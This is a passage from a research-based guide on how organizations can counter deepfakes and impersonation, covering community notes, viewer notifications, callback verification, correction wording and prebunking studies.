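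People share a post much less once a community note appears on it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, 6,757 of which displayed a note. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the two had similar histories before the note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than they otherwise would have.

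Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a larger drop in reposts, 62.0%. They used repost histories from October 2022 to June 2024 to compare changes in posts with notes to changes in matched posts without them. A later University of Giessen summary, *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, gives the figure as 61.2%. The two teams used different methods and periods, so the gap is not surprising.

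The effect over a post's whole life is much smaller, because notes arrive late. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes reduced total reposts by 11.6% and total views by 5.5%. If 13.5% of the later views equals 5.5% of all views, the later views made up only about 41% of the total. Nearly 60% of the views therefore came before anyone could read the note. Speed made a great difference:

| Time from post to displayed note | Reposts after the note | Reposts over the post's life |
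|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Notes that took more than 47 hours to appear were associated with a 13.6% increase in later views, and posts with few reposts often got slightly more after a note than expected. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a note can draw attention to a post people had stopped looking at. The notes may not have caused these increases, since the late ones may have gone to unusual posts. Still, an agency has little reason to push for a note on an old fake that hardly anybody is sharing.

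Most notes appear after the hours when a post spreads fastest. Chuai and colleagues measured a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its displayed note, while posts with notes took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. If Facebook posts spread at a similar pace, most of the Connolly clip's spread also happened before Meta removed it. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of notes on health posts, reports a median wait of six to seven hours for a first note and about as long again for the volunteers' verdict.

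The record for AI-generated video is mixed. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or video. AI-generated videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for a first note, compared with 9.1 hours for genuine videos with misleading captions. But 36% of the posts with AI-generated video eventually got a note with a settled verdict, compared with about 30% of the other video posts. The paper suggests that raters could agree more easily because the AI-generated videos had visible flaws. That advantage may shrink as the tools improve. Most posts with AI-generated video still got no verdict, and the dataset leaves out posts that never attracted a note.

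Missing notes may be a bigger problem than late ones. NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X before the US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with a similar system in the United States. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that this system had produced about 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors in a year and a half. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the notes covered 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

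AI programs now also write Community Notes on X. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts, 24 of them active. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so faster writing doesn't remove the wait for ratings. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) treats the raters' limited attention as the main constraint.

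An impersonated organization can't order a note, but it can make one easier to write and rate. Volunteers need something to cite, so a short page on the official website identifying the forged document would help them as well as people searching for the fake. Notes in simple language also did better in Slaughter and colleagues' data, although the researchers caution that the link may not be causal.

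X also shows notes about an image or video on other posts that contain the same file, so one good note can reach many copies. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes could follow a written claim from X to Bluesky, another social network. They took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026 and found at least one matching Bluesky post for 140 of them. Of the 916 matching posts, 438 appeared after the note was available. But in a test on new posts, only 72.6% of the matches their automated system made were correct, and a wrong note on a genuine announcement could confuse people. The study also excluded notes about impersonation accounts and AI-generated images or video, so its results apply better to a false claim about a bonfire ban than to a deepfake of the governor.

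A public note correcting a post sometimes leads the user to delete the post. Researchers at the University of Rochester and two other universities found that users were 32% more likely to delete posts with a public note than posts whose notes stayed private. The researchers detected no later drop in the amount of misleading material posted by users who had been publicly corrected.

### Telling the people who saw it

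Removing a fake or adding a note to it doesn't reach people who have already seen it and moved on. The platform often knows who those people are, but the impersonated body usually doesn't. In January 2018 Twitter emailed about 678,000 Americans who had followed, retweeted or liked accounts linked to a Russian propaganda organization. In 2020 Facebook announced that it would show messages directing people to the World Health Organization if they had interacted with harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed.

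X already notified people about notes on posts they had interacted with when Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that it would send users direct messages about Community Notes updates. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought the messages would largely repeat the existing system. Notices based on likes and reposts still miss most people who only watched the clip.

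In principle, the best response for an agency worried about exposing more people to a fake is to directly notify those who have already seen it. The notice can then name the fake, say what was false about it and link to the evidence. Experiments on familiar myths suggest that such explicit corrections help people update their beliefs. There is little published evidence on how many people open these notices, or whether they think less of the impersonated official afterwards. An agency requesting a removal can also ask the platform to notify viewers, though no general rule requires the platform to agree.

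Smaller organizations may find it easier to correct a fake without a public statement. A school whose head teacher's voice is faked in a message to parents can write to those parents, and a company can email the employees who received a forged memo. The sender should use a channel that the forger has not been using, or the correction may look like another fake.

### Calls, private messages and advertisements

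In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April, people posing as senior US officials had been sending private text messages and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former federal and state officials and their contacts. After building some rapport, they sent a link, supposedly to continue on another messaging platform, that could give them access to the target's accounts. In December 2025 the FBI said the activity dated back to 2023 and had included impersonations of White House and Cabinet-level officials and members of Congress.

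Correcting each fake message in public would make little sense, because hardly anyone but its target has heard it and the next target will hear a different one. The FBI's alert described the method instead. A reader new to the scam learns that a stranger may use an official's voice and ask to switch apps, but sees no false claim about any particular official, so there is almost nothing to misremember. The alert also works against later messages, which a denial of a single message would not.

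*‘AI can’t master the Cork accent’* (McGoldrick, 2026) reports that a deepfake video in June 2026 falsely claimed that Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, could help people make thousands of euros from a €250 investment. When a scam like this runs as a paid ad, the platform's advertising system chooses who sees it, so the impersonated person may never come across it. The European Union requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable public archive of their ads, and an official's staff can search it for the official's name. They should probably not teach the public to listen for a bad accent, because later fakes may get the accent right.

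Platforms can also screen ads before anyone sees them. In October 2024, Meta began testing a system that compares faces in suspicious ads with the profile pictures of public figures, and blocks the ad if it finds a match and confirms a scam. In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against ads, accounts and pages that impersonated government office holders, with a possible fine of S$1 million. Blocking an ad prevents both exposure and belief, but it doesn't stop impersonation by phone.

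### Checking through a known number

The FBI advised people to check a caller's identity by finding a phone number for the supposed caller on their own. The person hangs up, finds the number of the official's office on its website or an old letter, and calls to ask whether the official tried to reach them. This works because a scammer can copy a voice and fake the number on the screen but usually can't answer the office's real telephone. Calling back a number given in the message would reach the scammer again.

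The second channel should be one that the sender of the first message could not have compromised. If someone has taken over an official's messaging account, a reply to that account goes to the impostor even though the contact details are genuine. Families and small teams can also agree on a secret word in advance, as the FBI recommends.

A check also has to happen before the harm. In early 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, joined a video meeting where deepfakes impersonated the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. A company rule requiring that check before any large transfer would have been more reliable than the employee's judgment of the video, because it applies even when nobody is suspicious.

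Some experimental evidence supports warning people about fraud by phone. In a field experiment that Susanne Scheibe and colleagues published in 2014, people who had fallen for fraud before received a warning about a telemarketing scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher with telemarketing experience called them and pitched a mock scam. Warnings about the same scam and about a completely different one both made people less likely to accept outright. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals but lost some of its effect over time, while the warning about a different scam did not.

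In a 2022 study by Jeremy Burke and colleagues, short online lessons made people less willing to invest in fraudulent schemes. The benefit lasted at least three months for people who also received a reminder. Neither experiment used a cloned voice, and a stranger's pitch is probably easier to refuse than a request from a familiar official. Scheibe's result still supports describing the method, because a warning protected people from a scam it did not mention.

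## Who should issue the correction, and what should it say and show?

Readers seem to respond in much the same way to a correction from any messenger they find reasonably trustworthy. Explaining why something is false matters more than the order of the sentences. The case for keeping the fake out of the correction is fairly strong, although nobody seems to have compared replaying a deepfake, showing a still image from it and describing it in text.

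### The messenger

A governor's office knows whether the governor signed an advisory, but unlike most fact-checkers and newspapers, it has a stake in the answer. If readers care a lot about that stake, an impersonated office or organization might do better to let someone else issue the correction.

During the British general election of 2017, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, asked 1,841 people to rate the claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure". Most then read a fact-check explaining that EU migration cost the service about £160 million, while new technologies and better care had added ten times as much, and inflation and rising wages eighteen times as much. The researchers credited the same text to an unnamed independent fact-checking organization, the left-wing Guardian or the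 right-wing Daily Telegraph. A control group rated the claim again without reading the fact-check.

On a scale from 1 (strongly believe) to 5 (strongly disbelieve), the fact-check moved people toward disbelief by 0.19 points when it came from the independent organization, 0.28 from the Guardian and 0.30 from the Telegraph. The differences between the sources could be due to chance. After an average of 16 days, all three effects had nearly disappeared (−0.02, 0.04 and 0.06). The source did matter to people who had voted to leave the European Union, who tended to resist the Guardian's version but accept the same words from the Telegraph or the independent organization.

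All three sources were fairly respectable. Horvath and colleagues deliberately chose serious newspapers over tabloids, and they didn't include an official body, let alone one correcting a fake of itself. So the study shows that swapping one credible messenger for another makes little difference to most readers, but not what happens when readers distrust the messenger.

Corrections work less well when they come from a source readers distrust. For *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen had 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after numerous fish died. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, but either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility then withdrew the accusation. The journalist's withdrawal reduced reliance on the accusation more than the blogger's did, but only if readers learned about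 the source before they read the withdrawal. Learning about the source afterward made no difference, even though readers still had time to take it into account before answering the questions.

A correction should probably identify its sender at the start. If a ministry's statement circulates as a screenshot with the letterhead cropped out, it may lose any benefit of carrying the ministry's name.

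The evidence is less clear on what makes a source credible. *Processing political misinformation* suggests that being seen as honest matters more for a corrector than being seen as an expert, so a member of the reader's own political party may be the best person to correct a political falsehood. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, however, participants believed the original falsehood more than the retraction whether the retraction came from a source described as expert or from one described as trustworthy. They believed the two about equally only when the source was in the "credible" group.

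Official bodies can effectively correct falsehoods about their own subjects. *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Vraga and Bode, 2018) found that, in an experiment with simulated social media posts, a single correction from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reduced mistaken beliefs, while a single correction from another user did not. The CDC lost no credibility by issuing the correction. However, a later experiment by the same two researchers found that corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. Studies of expert corrections report larger effects on average than studies of non-expert corrections, but they also differ in other ways, such as what the corrections said. When researchers change only the name on the correction, the gap tends to shrink.

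Unlike the CDC, an impersonated ministry is denying something about itself. Earlier experiments suggested that skepticism does the most damage in this situation. But no published experiment appears to compare a denial from an impersonated body with the same denial from a fact-checker, so the choice between them rests partly on judgment.

The impersonated body should probably make the statement itself in nearly every case, because nobody else can confirm what it did or did not issue. If part of the audience distrusts it, it can also give its evidence to a messenger those people trust. A police chief accused of taking bribes might let the local newspaper examine the original recording used to make the fake, so that the newspaper can report its own findings instead of repeating the chief's word. For a vaccine hoax, family doctors may be better messengers than the ministry. According to *The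 Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), people with negative attitudes to vaccines also distrust health organizations that most of the public trusts.

### Corrections from ordinary users

Like a community note, a user's comment under a fake hardly adds to exposure. It doesn't reduce belief much either. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Six of the posts were false. In some groups, four of the false posts had a short comment from a user saying so, either on its own or with a link to a news organization's fact-check. These are the changes in how accurate people thought the false posts were, on a scale from 0 to 3:

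| Country | Comment only | Comment with a link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

The only statistically significant effect was in India, from comments with a link. British participants had little room to improve, since they rated the false posts at only about 0.85 without a correction, compared with roughly 1.5 in Brazil and India, judging by the percentages Altay and colleagues report. Links added little in any of the three countries, although Facebook's preview showed the fact-check's title and publisher. Participants couldn't click on the links, and longer comments might have worked better.

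An agency shouldn't count on its supporters to correct a fake in the comments. Supporters can still help by posting the agency's explanation there, because a reply with reasons and a source gives readers more information than "this is fake".

### An explanation fills the gap

The strongest advice about what a correction should say is to explain the falsehood. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn against relying on a simple retraction and recommend saying why the falsehood seemed plausible, why it is wrong and what is true instead.

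A denial alone leaves the gap that the mental-model account describes. In the waterworks report, withdrawing the accusation against the company left the dead fish unexplained. If the withdrawal had added that a virus killed them, readers could have replaced the company with the virus as the cause.

A replacement for the falsehood works best if it is no more complicated and explains the same things. Even then, the falsehood often keeps some of its influence.

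A correction of a deepfake may need to explain both the event in the story and the video itself. In the example of the missing town money, clearing the police chief leaves residents without a culprit, so if auditors have traced the money to a billing error, the correction should say so. Residents will also wonder why they can watch the chief confessing if he never did, and the easiest answer may be that he did it and is now lying. Telling them "Somebody used AI to change the words in his speech at the school" gives them a different answer.

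The experiments behind the theory used written news reports, so applying it to the video's existence is an inference. Early research on deepfake images points the same way, as people agreed less with a fake's message after an explanation of how the image was generated and why it was fake. The contrast between the one-line warnings and Dan's fuller fact-checks also fits, but those experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the explanation alone.

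Naming the maker can also help. The handbook advises that corrections work best when people are suspicious of the falsehood's source or its motives, so an impersonated organization can focus on who made the fake instead of attacking the person on screen. But an agency should name a culprit only if it has good evidence. If officials had guessed wrongly about who made the Mississippi advisory, they would have issued a falsehood themselves.

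Including an explanation doesn't make a correction's effect permanent. The fact-check about the National Health Service was detailed and offered an alternative account, but its effect disappeared within about two weeks.

### The order of the sentences

The order of the information in a correction seems to make little difference. Many guides recommend giving the true fact first, then the falsehood, then the explanation, and finally the fact again, an order often called a "truth sandwich".

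*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that began with the falsehood, began with the fact or gave only the fact. In the first experiment, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science, then a correction of about 560 words. The order of fact and myth didn't affect their general beliefs about climate change. But when asked how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, people who had read the fact first said 89% on average, compared with 77% for people who had read the myth first. The correct figure, given in the correction, was 97%. The researchers are cautious about this result because it depends on a single question. A second experiment, with 1,002 students of an online course, found no difference between the two orders.

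The other two experiments used corrections of about 65 words on subjects such as alcohol and sleep. When 99 people answered questions right away, every version worked about equally well. When 197 students answered after one or three weeks, every version still lowered belief compared with no correction, but starting with the myth worked slightly better than starting with the fact.

*The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) compared the truth sandwich with a simpler correction, which stated the falsehood and then the facts. In two experiments on false claims about cancer, with 1,046 people in total, the simpler correction worked just as well, immediately and after two weeks.

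The practical reason for putting the fact first is that people scrolling through a feed may see only the first line of a post, and an agency would rather they see "Bonfires are allowed" than "Bonfire ban from January 1". The readers in these experiments finished the corrections, so the results don't show what happens when people stop after one line.

Corrections that left out the myth worked about as well as those that started with it, and leaving it out avoids exposing new people to it. This is easy with a myth about sleep, because "alcohol disturbs sleep" contradicts the myth without mentioning it. A ministry can likewise announce that clinics are open, but people who have seen the fake video of the minister saying otherwise need to know that the announcement is about that video. Otherwise, they may assume that the announcement is older than the video.

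Most corrections should therefore mention the false claim, preferably once. Repeating it once just before the correction helps people notice the conflict, according to the studies that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite. The advice to stop at one repetition is more of a precaution against the illusory truth effect.

The verdict also needs to be hard to miss. In an experiment by Vraga and Bode, users posted links to fact-checks whose headlines didn't say whether the story was true, often because they were questions. Users could therefore cite the same fact-check for either answer, and readers believed whichever one they were given. "Did the governor ban bonfires?" is a poor headline for a correction because anyone who wants the ban to be real can share it as confirmation.

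### Replay, still or text

The body also has to decide how to show people which fake it means. Reposting the clip with a label is the most complete way, but it is hard to justify. It shows the whole fake to people who haven't seen it, and the earlier calculation suggested that this would usually create more believers than it removed. It may also harm people who have already seen the clip, since watching the deepfake of Nancy Pelosi a second time made American participants think even less of her.

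In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode (2025) advise against sharing a falsehood to debunk it because they found that audiences tend to assume the person sharing it agrees with it. Roughly 5% of Americans say they have shared false information to point out that it was false.

The researchers built a simulated Facebook feed with five posts and showed it to students at a large American university. One post carried a story from an unreliable website, either a false one about fluoride lowering intelligence or a true one about ticks whose bite causes an allergy to red meat. Both sounded implausible. The user who shared the story either repeated its claim or called it "bogus". Two other users replied with links to fact-checks and said the story was completely true or completely false.

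Whether the user called the story bogus or endorsed it had no effect on how true people thought it was, or on their attitudes or intentions. Right after seeing the feed, only about 30% of participants remembered that the user had called it false, and about a third said that the user had called it true. The replies did change people's beliefs, but they did so just as much when they "debunked" the true story about ticks, so comments can't be relied on to sort truth from falsehood.

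The experiment, which *Correcting What's True* describes in full, doesn't quite show that sharing a story to debunk it does harm, because it had no group that never saw the story. The analysis compared a user who called the story false with a user who called it true. It also compared replies with opposite replies, while Altay and colleagues compared them with no replies, so the effect of replies probably looks larger here than it would in their comparison. The participants were mostly first-year students, and the user sharing the story was a stranger who gave no evidence. People might read a familiar sheriff's words more carefully.

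But when a sheriff's office or a ministry posts a deepfake of its own official, the clip appears under the agency's name and logo, where people have learned to look for genuine videos. Viewers who miss the label could reasonably take it for an announcement, a problem that a stranger's account doesn't have.

A marked still image is a compromise that identifies the fake at a glance but leaves out the voice and movement. Whether it is safe depends on what it shows. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, found that false headlines were more convincing with realistic AI images that seemed to provide strong evidence for them. A frame of a minister standing at a lectern provides little evidence for a false claim because the scene is routine, but a frame of the minister accepting an envelope of cash conveys nearly the whole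 accusation, however it is labeled.

A text description of the fake adds the least exposure to it. People may not realize which clip the description refers to, but details such as the setting, the caption or the color of the minister's jacket can usually make that clear. There is also no sign that a fake video must be corrected with another video. In Hameleers and van der Meer's experiment with 982 American participants, fact-checks reduced the credibility of false stories by about the same amount whether the stories came as text, AI-generated images or real video taken out of context.

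That experiment varied the form of the fake, not that of the correction. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) compared text, infographics and videos, but for lessons on spotting deepfakes, not for corrections of a particular one. There seems to be no direct test of whether replaying a deepfake in a correction works better or worse than showing a still or describing it in text, so the preference for text rests on the harm of exposing people to the fake and on Vraga and Bode's results with written stories.

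Showing forged documents and scam messages is a reasonable exception. People need to recognize the message on their phone, and a picture of a letter is not much more persuasive than a description of it. The agency should cover any link, phone number or QR code in the picture, or some readers will use it. Stamping "fake" across the middle makes it harder to crop out the label and share the forgery again.

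### A deepfake that corrects a falsehood

Lu's *Fighting fake news with fake faces* tested "deepfake self-debunking", a correction in which a deepfake shows the person who spread a false claim taking it back. The 1,346 participants each watched one of four videos of Donald Trump. In three, an AI-generated Trump retracted his false statements about wind energy, either seriously, with friendly humor or with biting satire. The fourth was a genuine video of him talking about government spending.

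All three deepfakes reduced false beliefs about wind energy compared with the genuine video, but they didn't change support for wind energy policies. Friendly humor worked better than satire among Trump's supporters, apparently because the two differed in how much viewers mentally argued back. Scherer reports in *Lessons learned*, a newsletter from Harvard's school of public health, that nearly 80% of participants recognized that the video they watched was fake. As in the confession experiments, a deepfake influenced people who knew it was fake, but here it moved them toward the truth.

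One objection is that this creates another impersonation. If nearly 80% recognized the fakes, roughly a fifth may have come away thinking that Trump had really changed his mind about wind turbines. Even if the clip corrected their beliefs about energy, it would have given them a false belief about a president. Once somebody copies the clip without its context, it also becomes an ordinary deepfake that misrepresents a politician's views. Scherer raises the ethical tension but does not resolve it.

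We also can't separate the effect of seeing the deepfake of Trump from the effect of hearing the correct facts about wind energy, because the comparison video was about a different subject. A plain written correction might have worked as well.

Lu's method has little to offer an impersonated official, because it is meant for people who spread falsehoods themselves and may never retract them. An impersonated official will readily deny the fake on camera, as Zelensky did in 2022. A ministry that answered a deepfake of its minister with another deepfake would also weaken its own case that people should trust videos only from official channels.

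### A model correction

Suppose a deepfake circulates in which an invented health minister, Clara Venn, tells parents that the measles vaccine is unsafe and that they should cancel their children's appointments. The ministry has found the genuine speech from which somebody made it. It could publish this notice, which is 59 words long:

> Ministry of Health: Measles vaccinations are continuing as normal. A fake video appears to show the health minister, Clara Venn, telling parents to cancel appointments. Somebody used AI to change the words of her March 3 speech on hospital funding. You can watch the original on the ministry's website. If your child has a vaccination appointment, please keep it.

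The ministry's name comes first because the waterworks experiment suggests that a source's credibility helps only if readers know the source before they read the correction. "Measles vaccinations are continuing as normal" then gives the most important fact in words that someone who has never heard of the video can understand. Its placement is a matter of judgment, meant to help people who read only one line.

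The sentence about the fake states the video's claim once and puts the word "fake" before it, so that readers who skim will see both. It also gives the reason for the notice, so people who haven't seen the video are less likely to wonder why the ministry is reassuring them. It leaves out the allegation that the vaccine is unsafe, because anyone who has seen the video will recognize it from the cancelled appointments, and other readers don't need a new worry about side effects. If many parents had started asking about safety, the ministry would have to answer that question too, preferably through doctors.

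"Somebody used AI to change the words of her March 3 speech" explains why the video exists. The ministry doesn't name who made the fake because, in this example, it doesn't know. If it hadn't found the original speech, it could use another fact people can check, such as where the minister was that day. It should say AI was involved only if it has evidence, since an ordinary editing program or an impressionist could have produced the same result.

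The link to the original lets skeptical readers compare the two versions without relying on the ministry's word. Probably few people will click on it, and links added little to the users' comments in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. But journalists, fact-checkers and volunteers writing notes on the fake will need it. The ministry should publish the whole speech, because a short extract would make people suspect that it had cut something out.

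The request to keep the appointment tells parents what to do and repeats the fact without mentioning cancellation again. Tests of the truth sandwich don't suggest that this ending makes the correction more convincing, but a parent who only partly believes the notice may still take the child to the clinic.

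## Does warning people in advance work?

The health ministry in the last example could publish its notice only after somebody had faked Clara Venn's speech, but it might have prepared parents beforehand. Advance warnings seem to help people recognize manipulation, and they make specific false claims a little less believable, but the effects are often small and many fade within weeks. Most of the experiments measured whether people could spot a fake, which isn't the same as whether it influenced them.

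### The vaccine analogy

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one later. McGuire reasoned that people who had seen a weak version of an argument, and learned why it was wrong, would resist a stronger version in the same way.

An inoculation message has two parts. The forewarning tells people that somebody may try to mislead them, which should put them on their guard. The weakened example shows a mild or silly version of the falsehood or trick and explains what is wrong with it. Many researchers use "prebunking" and "inoculation" interchangeably, but Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, reserve "inoculation" for messages that include the forewarning.

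An agency can warn people about a manipulation technique such as fearmongering, about deepfakes in general, or about a particular fake it expects. Only the last kind of warning has to mention a false claim about an official.

### Teaching people a technique

The largest tests have run as ads on social media. In an experiment published in 2022, Google's Jigsaw unit showed about 5.4 million American YouTube users a short cartoon about emotional language or false choices, and almost a million watched at least 30 seconds. According to the University of Bristol's *Experiment on YouTube shows potential to ‘inoculate’ millions of users against misinformation*, 22,632 people then answered a quiz question. Those who had seen a cartoon recognized the technique about 5% to 10% more often than those who had not.

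van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tried something similar on Instagram with a 19-second video. It warned viewers that posts may play on their emotions and gave an invented headline as the weakened example: "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". The ad reached 375,597 users in Britain aged 18 to 34 in February 2025. Between one and ten days later, the researchers showed users a different made-up headline and asked whether it was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma.

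The researchers collected 403 answers from people who had watched at least half of the video and 403 from people who had not seen it. Of the viewers, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the others, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later, they repeated the quiz and collected 676 answers, probably from different people. The gap was 22 points (66.4% against 44.0%).

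This is a large effect for such a short video, but the comparison probably overstates it. Instagram does not let researchers assign ads at random, so they used birth months, with people born in April, July or October as the control group. That would be close to random if they had counted everyone else as a viewer. But of the people the ad reached, the researchers sent the quiz only to the 45,285 (about 12%) who watched half of the video. People who sit through a video about manipulation may already be better at noticing it. Even if the video caused the whole 21-point difference, the average gain across everyone the ad reached would be only about 2.6 points, assuming that it did nothing for people who scrolled past.

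The control group's low score is also odd. Guessing would give 50%, but most of the control group chose the wrong answer, as did two in five of the people who watched the video. Perhaps some participants didn't know what a false dilemma was.

The method is at least cheap. At the reported $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign would have cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched half of the video.

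Randomized surveys find smaller effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos with 19,735 people. The videos covered scapegoating, taking material out of context, and discrediting opponents, and came from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Viewers became better at telling manipulative posts from ordinary ones and made better decisions about what to share. The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen viewer would outscore a randomly chosen non-viewer about 52% to 61% of the time. The 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones.

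*Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics* reports a test of three other videos on 1,583 people. All three helped people notice manipulative posts, but only the one about polarization made them better at telling manipulative posts from harmless ones.

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Jigsaw funded the Instagram study, some Jigsaw staff co-wrote the European one, and Sander van der Linden co-wrote both. Tests by other groups would be welcome, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

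### What a quiz answer shows

People who answer a quiz question correctly can name a trick when asked about it, but they may still miss it while scrolling, believe the claim or think worse of the person it attacks. Van der Linden and colleagues say that recognizing a technique is only a first step toward resisting it, and that the single question on Instagram could not measure how credible people found the headline.

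The warning also has to cover the technique the fake uses. A deepfake of a minister announcing a deadly outbreak is fearmongering, so the Instagram video might well have helped people question it. The fake Mississippi advisory was a dull list of restrictions under a state seal, and nothing in it would have reminded a viewer of the yoga headline. An impersonation deceives people mainly about who is speaking, so lessons on emotional language cover only some fakes. Genuine emergency messages can also be frightening.

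A technique video contains no false claims about officials, which is its main advantage, but it still exposes viewers to some falsehood. The yoga ad appeared about 889,000 times, and nearly nine in ten of the people it reached left before the halfway point. If the headline came early, some of them may have seen the claim about yoga without the explanation. Nobody measured what they remembered. An agency that makes a video like this should choose an example that would do no harm if a few people believed it.

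### Warning people about deepfakes in general

Generic training about deepfakes has a mixed record. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) gave some participants a written warning about the threat and characteristics of deepfakes and others a game in which they tried to identify them. The rest received neither. Participants then watched a political deepfake, such as one of Joe Biden speaking in favor of abortion rights, according to one of the researchers in The Conversation.

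Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes, more willing to look for information and debunk fakes, and less likely to find the message credible. But watching a deepfake that contradicted their views led people to agree more with its disinformation. This is surprising, because people usually accept claims that fit their views more readily than claims that don't. Perhaps those who already agreed with the message could not increase their agreement as much.

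*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, a preregistered experiment with 297 people, found a clearer benefit. Participants watched either a video that warned them about deepfakes and analyzed a weakened example, or an unrelated video, and then judged whether each of ten clips was real. The inoculated group scored 0.625 standard deviations higher. The reported confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.32, isn't centered on that figure and seems to describe the difference in raw scores. If so, the inoculated group classified about one more clip in ten correctly.

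*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of training for recognizing AI-generated images. One group read tips about common errors, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible shadows. Another read the same tips with an example image beside each. A third played a game with 30 seconds to click on the error. The fourth practiced on ten images and learned the answer after each one, and the fifth read a paragraph explaining how image generators work.

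The researchers ran the experiment with 1,200 Americans, then repeated it with 600 others after registering their predictions. These are the percentages of deepfake images that people recognized, with an asterisk where a group did significantly better than people with no training:

| Training | First study, right away | First study, two weeks later | Second study, right away | Second study, two weeks later |
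|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Written tips | 68.8* | 68.1 | 79.8* | 75.8 |
| Tips with example images | 74.3* | 68.4 | 81.1* | 77.5* |
| Game | 65.7 | 61.5 | 77.7* | 75.1 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| How generators work | 64.5 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 69.3 |

Tips with pictures did best in both studies, and their advantage lasted two weeks in the second study but not in the first. The game helped only in the second study, where it also led people to mistake more of the real images for fakes. Practice and technical knowledge did not help significantly in either study. In the first study, three of the five kinds of training made people less willing to share images they had recognized as fake, but this did not recur in the second.

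The tips will also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made most of their examples with DALL-E 3, an older image generator, and newer tools rarely merge people's fingers. Someone who has learned to check the hands may feel reassured by a fake with normal-looking hands.

Results for video are also mixed. Huang and Hu found that tips on recognizing deepfakes improved detection, but a week later accuracy was high in every group, so it is hard to tell whether the tips still helped. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (2025), Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta gave 1,361 people in Switzerland a brief lesson and asked them to judge ten-second clips, including high-quality deepfakes. The lesson had no direct effect, although its usefulness depended on people's media literacy and previous experience with deepfakes. Lessons on visual flaws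 may not help much when the flaws are hard to see.

Few of these experiments show how the fake affected people's opinions, and the ones that do are discouraging. Most viewers still judged John Carter guilty after Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning, and tips on spotting false news did little to protect opinions of Pelosi and Buma. On this evidence, an agency shouldn't expect a campaign about deepfakes to protect an official's reputation when a fake appears.

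### Preparing people for a specific claim

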